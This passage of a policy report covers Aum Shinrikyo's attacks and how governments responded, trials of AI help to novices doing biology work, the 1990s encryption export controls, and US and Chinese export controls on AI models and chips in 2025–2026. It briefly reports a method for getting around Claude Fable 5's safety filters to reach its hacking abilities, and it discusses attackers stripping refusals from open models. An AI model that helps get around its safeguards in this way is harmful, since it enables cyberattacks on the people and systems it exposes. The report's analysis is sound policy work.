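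"We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). As with the American warnings about Iraq in 1989, the people in charge had good information but did not act on it in time.

### What governments changed

Police arrested about 400 members in the months after the subway attack. The government withdrew Aum's religious status in October 1995. But in 1997 an official panel decided not to outlaw the group under Japan's anti-subversion law, according to the US State Department's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000).

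Parliament took a narrower approach in 1999, when it passed a law to control organizations that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. The law lets the Public Security Intelligence Agency, a domestic intelligence service, inspect such a group's buildings and require a report on its activities every three months. A separate commission decides whether to renew the surveillance, and recent renewals have been for three years at a time. Aum had 11,400 members in Japan in 1995, and its successor groups had about 1,650 in 2021. One of them, Aleph, refused to file its reports that year.

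In the United States, the FBI revised its plans for chemical and biological attacks in June 1995. It also told all 56 of its domestic field offices to hold exercises with local emergency services (O'Neill 1995, *Statement of John P. O'Neill*, Senate testimony).

These measures would do little to reveal a new group. The Japanese law applies only after an organization has committed mass murder, so it could not have let inspectors into Aum's buildings before the Matsumoto attack. Even after it, officials would first have had to show that Aum was responsible. Emergency exercises can save lives once an attack has begun, but they do not help police find the people planning it.

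### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

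Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks imitated steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
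|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completion rate the researchers had assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI did not significantly affect the main result, which was whether participants completed all three core tasks. It helped most clearly with growing cells, though this benefit was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

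Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

The trial was easier than a real weapons project in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they had much less time and experience than Aum's scientists. A trained scientist moving into an unfamiliar field could ask a model better questions than a beginner and would notice more of its mistakes. A trial with experienced scientists would be closer to Aum's situation.

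The models in the trial are also old. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. If open-weight models have caught up in biology as quickly as in general ability, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by about spring 2026.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger benefit on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps beginners more with written problems than with practical work.

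Anthropic has since treated its newer models as more dangerous. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as reaching the lower of two risk thresholds, which concerns help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. The lower threshold is more relevant to a group like Aum, which worked with known agents. However, Anthropic uses these thresholds to decide what precautions to take, and they do not measure how often a user would succeed in a laboratory.

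AI has probably lowered the barrier that stopped Aum, but there is no good evidence that AI has removed it. A model can explain a method and suggest why an experiment failed, but unless automated equipment takes over more of the work, somebody still has to do it by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Better advice would also have been of limited use to Aum while its scientists were afraid to report failure.

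### What investigators can see, and the cost of looking harder

Aum was conspicuous because it was large, violent and careless. Five people running a downloaded model on their own computer would have no headquarters for neighbours to complain about, might commit no earlier crimes and would leave the developer no record of their questions. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon points out in reply to Chan that laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprint of older weapons programmes.

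A small group may still have to buy equipment, order DNA from companies that can screen requests, or recruit someone with the right skills. It may also test its weapon or alarm a relative. Chan proposes that the United States and China share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, which could help connect these warning signs across borders.

Governments could improve detection without watching people who have given no cause for suspicion. Local officials could have a laboratory to test strange samples, and companies could have a contact for reporting odd orders. Police forces could pool related cases before any one force has enough evidence for a raid. These measures would have helped with Aum, whose neighbours, suppliers and victims' families had all noticed something wrong.

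Searching for groups before anyone reports them would affect many more innocent people. Japan had recognized about 200,000 religious groups by 1995. A check that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have put about 200 harmless groups under investigation. Similarly, most people who ask an AI model about dangerous diseases are probably students, doctors or researchers.

Even surveillance of a group with a proven record of violence has drawbacks. *Alleged Persecution of Cult Investigated* (Watanabe, 1995) reported that American activists visited Tokyo in May 1995 because they were worried about mass arrests of Aum members and the removal of children from their families. Thirty years after the attack, the surveillance still extends to Asahara's family. In March 2025, officials tried to inspect the flat where his widow and second son lived. The widow reportedly refused, and police searched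 the flat the next month. The son is now seeking damages from the government, according to *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (Adnkronos, 2026). The authorities had some reason for their interest, since Asahara once named this son as his successor and members of Aleph have called for the son's return.

It would be reasonable to require specific evidence and a judge's approval before police search anyone suspected of planning an attack with AI, and to set an end date for any surveillance. These limits would protect most users of AI models, but police would miss a careful group that bought little and told nobody. Finding such a group might require routine monitoring of private computers and laboratories. That would seriously intrude on privacy for an uncertain benefit, especially since the police in 1994 had traces of sarin from an Aum site and still waited four months to act.

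## Encryption in the 1990s: export controls on software that could be copied

Aum Shinrikyo had to buy chemicals and equipment, which gave sellers and customs officers a chance to notice something odd. Encryption software could spread without any such purchase. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad through the licensing system it used for weapons, but abandoned most of the effort in January 2000. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts the dispute, which became known as the Crypto Wars.

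### Why software counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, depended on its targets using weak encryption or none. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted a State Department official's explanation that the controls were needed because better encryption products would help foreign targets, including armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, hide information from the United States.

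The State Department classed encryption as a munition. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption products to the Commerce Department, but the rules stayed strict. Posting an encryption program on a website counted as exporting it, unless the author took precautions to stop people abroad from downloading it. Officials judged each application by whether the export suited US national security and foreign policy interests, and had no more specific test. Other software was exempt if it was already public or if foreign suppliers sold it, but encryption was not. Exporting encryption code on a floppy disk required a licence, even though exporting the same code in a printed book did not.

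### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have recalled the copies already abroad. Printed material was exempt from the controls, so supporters also published PGP's code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of a later version and rebuilt the program.

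The Clinton administration had meanwhile proposed a compromise in April 1993, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. Each chip sent a block of data along with the call so that investigators could identify the right key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check on this block was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, after 65,536 attempts on average, and then use the chip's encryption without the escrow. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, since foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys were held by the US government.

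### Limits on key length

The government also let companies export weak encryption. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. An attacker who knows the encryption method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export certain products with 40-bit keys.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The last column below gives the search time for each key length at that speed.

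| Key length | US export rule for ordinary commercial products | Possible keys | Time to try all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Quick approval from 1992 | 1.1 x 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | From 1996 if the company promised to develop key recovery; from the end of 1998 without that promise | 7.2 x 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | Widely exportable from January 2000 | 3.4 x 10^38 | 1.2 x 10^20 years |

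The 40-bit limit had already looked weak in 1995, when a French student used about 120 workstations to break one 40-bit session of the Netscape web browser in eight days. Like today's compute thresholds, the limit was a fixed number that became outdated as computing improved, so it left law-abiding customers with less and less protection.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose code filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. He sued after officials told him that he needed a licence for the code, for instructions in English and for the academic paper describing the method, although they later dropped the claim about the paper.

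The case depended on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the machine instructions a computer runs. The government argued that it was controlling what the software did, not the ideas in it. On 6 May 1999 the appeals court rejected that argument, two to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech applied.

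The licensing system failed the judges' review because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court. The judges left open whether object code was speech. They noted that the government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, which can justify a restraint on publication in very rare cases.

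The ruling never became binding precedent, because the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

### Why the controls fell

Under the rules of January 2000, American companies could export products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post public source code online if they notified the government. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute the retreat from export controls to court rulings and executive action. The order of events helps show how much each contributed.

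Because anyone could copy encryption software, export controls were useless against a determined user. The encryption program PGP had spread abroad by 1991, yet the US government kept restricting exports for more than eight years afterward.

The courts probably mattered less than *Bernstein*'s fame suggests. Hagemann's *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again* dates the start of the relaxation to 1996, well before the appeals court ruled. The 2000 rules also freed commercial products sold as object code, which the judges had not ruled on. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the ruling would force a complete rethink of policy only if it survived, and called that a huge "if". However, the threat of losing in court may well explain the lenient treatment of public source code.

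Pressure from American industry, strengthened by foreign competition, fits the timing best. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies could therefore argue that the rules cost them sales without keeping strong encryption from foreign buyers. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, a bill to lift most of the controls, gained overwhelming support in the late 1990s, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015), and more than half of the House sponsored it. Congress never passed the bill, but the administration risked losing control of the policy if it did nothing.

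### What the controls achieved, and what they cost

The controls were more effective against ordinary users than the story of PGP suggests. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and a few American companies made most of that software. Netscape, for example, offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and one with 40-bit encryption abroad. As a result, many foreigners who never thought about encryption were easier to spy on for much of the 1990s.

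It is unclear how much of the delay the rules caused, because encryption was also hard to use. In a 1999 experiment, Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Strong encryption did not become the default on most phones and messaging services until the 2010s, long after the controls had ended.

The weak settings also remained in use after the rules were relaxed. Web servers had to communicate with foreign browsers, so programmers built "export-grade" options into servers and browsers, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers published FREAK, an attack that exploited these options. An attacker between a user and a website altered the opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit export key. (These keys work differently from those in the table, and 512 bits is weak for them.) Faulty software on the user's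 side accepted the key. The attacker could break it in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing, then read the traffic. A similar attack, Logjam, followed in May. Americans were still vulnerable fifteen years after the relaxation because of a policy meant to expose foreign targets.

### How spies and police adapted

The FBI had feared that encryption would make wiretaps useless. When the White House announced the relaxation of export controls in September 1999, it also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence. Investigators increasingly bypassed the encryption. That year FBI agents secretly installed a device on the computer of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected organized crime figure, to record the password for his PGP files. Britain passed a law in 2000 that let police order suspects to hand over keys.

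American courts began collecting figures on encryption in wiretaps in 2001. The report for 2012 was the first to list any cases in which encryption had kept investigators from reading messages, and it listed four. The figures understate the problem somewhat, because police might not request a wiretap they expect to fail. The conflict returned with encrypted phones. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock the iPhone of a mass shooter, Syed Farook, and eventually paid an outside company to unlock it. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* opens with this episode.

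In 2013, newspapers revealed the NSA's methods by publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency hacked devices, obtained data from companies, and spent about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products. These methods let the agency keep reading a great deal of traffic. But anyone who finds a hidden weakness can exploit it, so the NSA had recreated the main danger of export-grade encryption without a public debate.

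### Whether model weights are speech

*Bernstein* matters for AI because a law against publishing model weights would also restrict what people may put online. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the US government that its policy on open models might have to be tailored to the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that people can read source code but not weights, because a billion numbers mean nothing even to an expert until a computer runs them. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing one over may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct.

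An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", but concedes that this is contestable. Rozenshtein's distinction seems closer to the reasoning in *Bernstein*, which relied on evidence that cryptographers read and discuss source code. But Rozenshtein accepts that a ban might violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model. Research papers and training code would have a much stronger claim to protection than weights, so methods could still spread under a valid ban on publishing weights.

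No court has settled whether model weights are speech, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system whether or not weights are speech. The faults in the encryption rules suggest that these protections would be published criteria, a firm deadline and a right to appeal to a court. They would be an easy way for a regulator to prepare for a ruling that weights are speech, though a firm deadline is hard to combine with tests as uncertain as those on Kimi K3.

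### Encryption, centrifuges and weights

Gomes argued in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Gomes reasons that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods but failed on encryption because people could copy it. Restricting weights would similarly push users toward smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies that nobody monitors. Gomes would let weights circulate and regulate the chips instead. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in periodically with an authority or lose some of their functions.

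The comparison is accurate for copying, but less so for making and running a model.

| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | Centrifuge plant | Leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first one | One skilled programmer | A large engineering programme | A company with a large computing cluster |
| Making another | Seconds or minutes | Months or years of precision manufacturing | Hours |
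| Running it | A personal computer | An industrial site with uranium | About twenty data-centre chips for Kimi K3 |

A government could never have controlled encryption through hardware, because any home computer could run it. Advanced AI needs expensive chips, which gives Gomes's proposal a chance that the NSA never had. This need also weakens the claim that controls on weights must fail as encryption controls did, because it leaves few potential publishers to regulate. Foreign availability remains a problem. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, places Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier, and American rules on exporting weights do not govern whether its Chinese developer publishes them.

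Industry is also less united than it was over encryption. An August letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends open weights as good for competition and American leadership, much as software companies defended encryption. But companies that sell access to closed models could gain from limits on free rivals. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting restrictions that would remove what makes open-weight models useful.

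Gomes partly acknowledges a weakness in hardware controls. Older chips without the controls will keep working for years and can run published models. The number of chips needed for a given ability also falls. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. If the cost of Kimi K3's abilities fell as fast, the $1,440 a day assumed earlier for renting its chips would drop to about $5. This is only a rough guide, because prices can fall for reasons other than better hardware or smaller models. But a model that runs on a home computer would be as hard to control through chips as PGP was. Gomes's rules would therefore work better for monitoring new training runs than for restricting the use of published models.

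Controls on model weights also differ from controls on encryption in whom they have to stop. The NSA benefited whenever an ordinary target used weak default encryption, even if experts had PGP. A government worried about AI-assisted attacks is concerned with the few people who would seek out a capable model and remove its refusals. They resemble the people who downloaded PGP more than those who used their browser's default encryption. Controls as easy to evade as the encryption rules were would mostly inconvenience everyone else, including defenders who could use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

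## Export controls on AI models in the United States and China

The Commerce Department extended export controls to AI model weights in January 2025, 25 years after the US government gave up most of its controls on encryption software. It never enforced that rule. In June 2026 it used other powers to restrict foreign use of two Anthropic models, and in October China proposed its own export controls. The United States then turned its attention to the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad, which they need to develop a new model before they can publish it.

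### The January 2025 rule on closed models

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the list of controlled technologies. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that the new category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign recipients, although companies from a list of friendly countries could receive them without one if they met security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US controls, and fine-tuned versions of those weights.

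The US rule exempted open-weight models from licensing, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not if it had already published them. The rule could help keep unpublished weights in trusted hands, but it did not stop developers from publishing them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025). The formal repeal came 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of the rule's text, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

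### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

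Amazon had told the government about a possible way around Fable 5's filters, and officials thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The method reportedly gave users access to the model's full hacking ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said the government had not given written details to support its position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

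Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a French visitor using Fable 5 in Ohio but not an American using it in Paris. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

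Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the approved American organizations operated and defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the original order. On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

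Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing these models, but Axios could not determine how the company had dealt with the original problem. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI complied and called the limit a short-term step.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

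Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick cited. The first, in a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain why a risk involving those countries justified a rule for citizens of every country, including close allies.

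It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

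The government might reply that access allows distillation, so a hosted service may gradually transfer what the developer is trying to keep. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak under existing rules. BIS does not count potential access to a technology as a release of it. Its rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

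The distillation argument would fit a customer who sends millions of questions much better than one who sends ten, but the order did not distinguish between them. Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which an individual answer would be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. His theory might cover working attack code, but the order named the two models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

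Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never settle the question. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The encryption rules of the 1990s similarly left officials free to decide individual cases.

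### What the shutdown showed about hosted models

The order, a letter to one company, almost immediately ended public use of two models worldwide, and a second letter could restore it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the shutdown, and no government had a similar way to stop people from using them.

It was also a crude measure. Axios reports that the loss weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. The order cut off American users too, whom Lutnick had not meant to restrict. A developer that had already verified its customers could have blocked fewer of them. But a business customer may employ thousands of people of many nationalities, which is probably why Lutnick's partial solution was a list of approved organizations and their staff.

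The episode also gave foreign customers a good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup. A European ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it without warning because of a dispute between an American company and American officials. If more customers respond by using open-weight models, the US government will have less influence the next time it restricts a closed one.

### The July letter on open weights

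*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that by July the Washington debate had turned to bans on open-weight models from particular countries and to mandatory labels that show where a model came from. A ban on Chinese models could protect American companies from the models' hidden flaws, but it would have little effect on criminals, who could still download the files from a foreign site.

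The industry's answer, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. It lists more than 250 companies and organizations as supporters, including chip makers (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), cloud companies, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and many start-ups that build on other companies' models. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, also signed, but Anthropic is not listed.

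The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a ban, mainly for these reasons:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and simulate attacks.
- Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and find faults that the developer of a closed one might miss.
- If most people depend on a few closed models, a failure or theft at one company affects all of them.
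- Businesses can keep their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

The June shutdown supports the point about dependence, since everyone using Fable 5 lost it at once. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing support for their point about outside scrutiny. When researchers find a flaw in a program, its users can protect themselves by installing a corrected version. If researchers find that a published model helps with attacks, the developer can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

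The case for restricting releases rests on that difference and on test results such as those in which Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network. Defenders also need time to repair the weaknesses a model finds. A hospital may learn of a weakness on the same day as an attacker and take months to fix it. A staged release, in which approved defenders get a capable model first, would address this problem better than a permanent ban. The June list of infrastructure operators was an improvised example of a staged release.

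### Why China encourages open weights

The Chinese government supports the release of open-weight models, even though it tightly controls information and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. Cheung and Wang attribute this support partly to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models for free. It also lets Chinese chip makers adapt their hardware to those models, which reduces dependence on Nvidia's software.

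Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release their models' weights. A Z.ai executive said in 2025 that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so the company had to release open models to reach them. Chinese legal scholars also value independence from foreign suppliers. A ministry or bank with its own copy of the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off its access.

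An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced models creates little danger for China because most people lack the computers to use them at a threatening scale. This is only partly reassuring, because a small but well-funded group could rent the chips to run Kimi K3, and a successful attack would not require thousands of copies.

Chinese officials and scholars have also considered limits. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier system in which developers would register basic open-source technology, undergo a security assessment for the most advanced technology, and in principle not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed banning the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

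Cheung and Wang cite an early July Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or thefts of AI technology as national security offences.

### The October draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The technologies include large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. Companies would have to register before exporting anything listed. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

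*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) describes a post that provides most of the detail on how the controls would work. The post is from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account connected with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft sets three criteria for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability among the top ten in the world. China would also ban exports of models trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

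The draft covers transfers of the technology itself but not use over the internet. A Chinese company could still offer a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface. This is almost the reverse of the June order to Anthropic. The exemption makes sense if China mainly wants to keep its technology from foreign competitors, because customers of a hosted model do not receive the weights. It could also help prevent misuse, but only if the developer monitors those customers.

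According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered within a week of the proposal and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording implies that publishing weights counts as an export and requires registration. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters. A week is very little time to seriously examine what a model can do, so the registrations are weak evidence that China tests for dangerous abilities before release. According to the same post, most AI technology would remain free to export.

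Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have met the size test if the draft had existed in July. But a developer could avoid that test by distilling a large model into one with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test would cover the smaller model only while it remained among the world's ten best. Huang's proposal targets a fixed level of capability, so it would still cover a model that helps to make weapons even if ten better models appeared.

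### Limits on overseas data centres

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies such access. Overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

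BIS began to close the gap on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that chip sales to Chinese-owned companies needed a licence wherever those companies operated. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) notes that data centres that already had such chips could keep using them for the time being. The guidance did not settle what should happen when a Chinese company rented chips owned by a company from another country.

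Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one computing cluster between buildings.

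The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for the systems that recommend products or posts.

This approach avoids the main legal weakness of the order to Anthropic. BIS controls the shipment of the chip, which is clearly an export, and makes permission depend on who will use it, so it does not have to argue that renting a chip over the internet is also an export. Enforcement is harder, because a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and its operator may have reasons not to look closely. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns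 of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

| Measure | What it controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Private weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Published weights |
| US order, June 2026 (withdrawn after 18 days) | Foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | All other models |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Transfer abroad of 23 AI technologies, including the most advanced models | Use through apps, websites and programming interfaces |
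| US rule, November 2026 | Chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Smaller amounts of computing, and models already published |

### Distillation and the delayed models

Closed-model developers can also restrict what their rivals learn from their models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut Moonshot out of their services, and that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta. One company's defences are therefore of limited use unless its competitors have similar ones. If any capable model is downloadable, a rival can also distil it on its own computers, and the developer cannot cut off access.

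Agreement on common defences may be difficult. Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the July letter, which defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and asks for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying. Their defence is reasonable, since companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes this from a competitor collecting millions of answers through false accounts.

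In late November, reports suggested that the restrictions were slowing Chinese developers. According to KIberblick, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but was now aiming for the end of the year, and the new US rules could delay the release until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing, the interval between its leading models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027.

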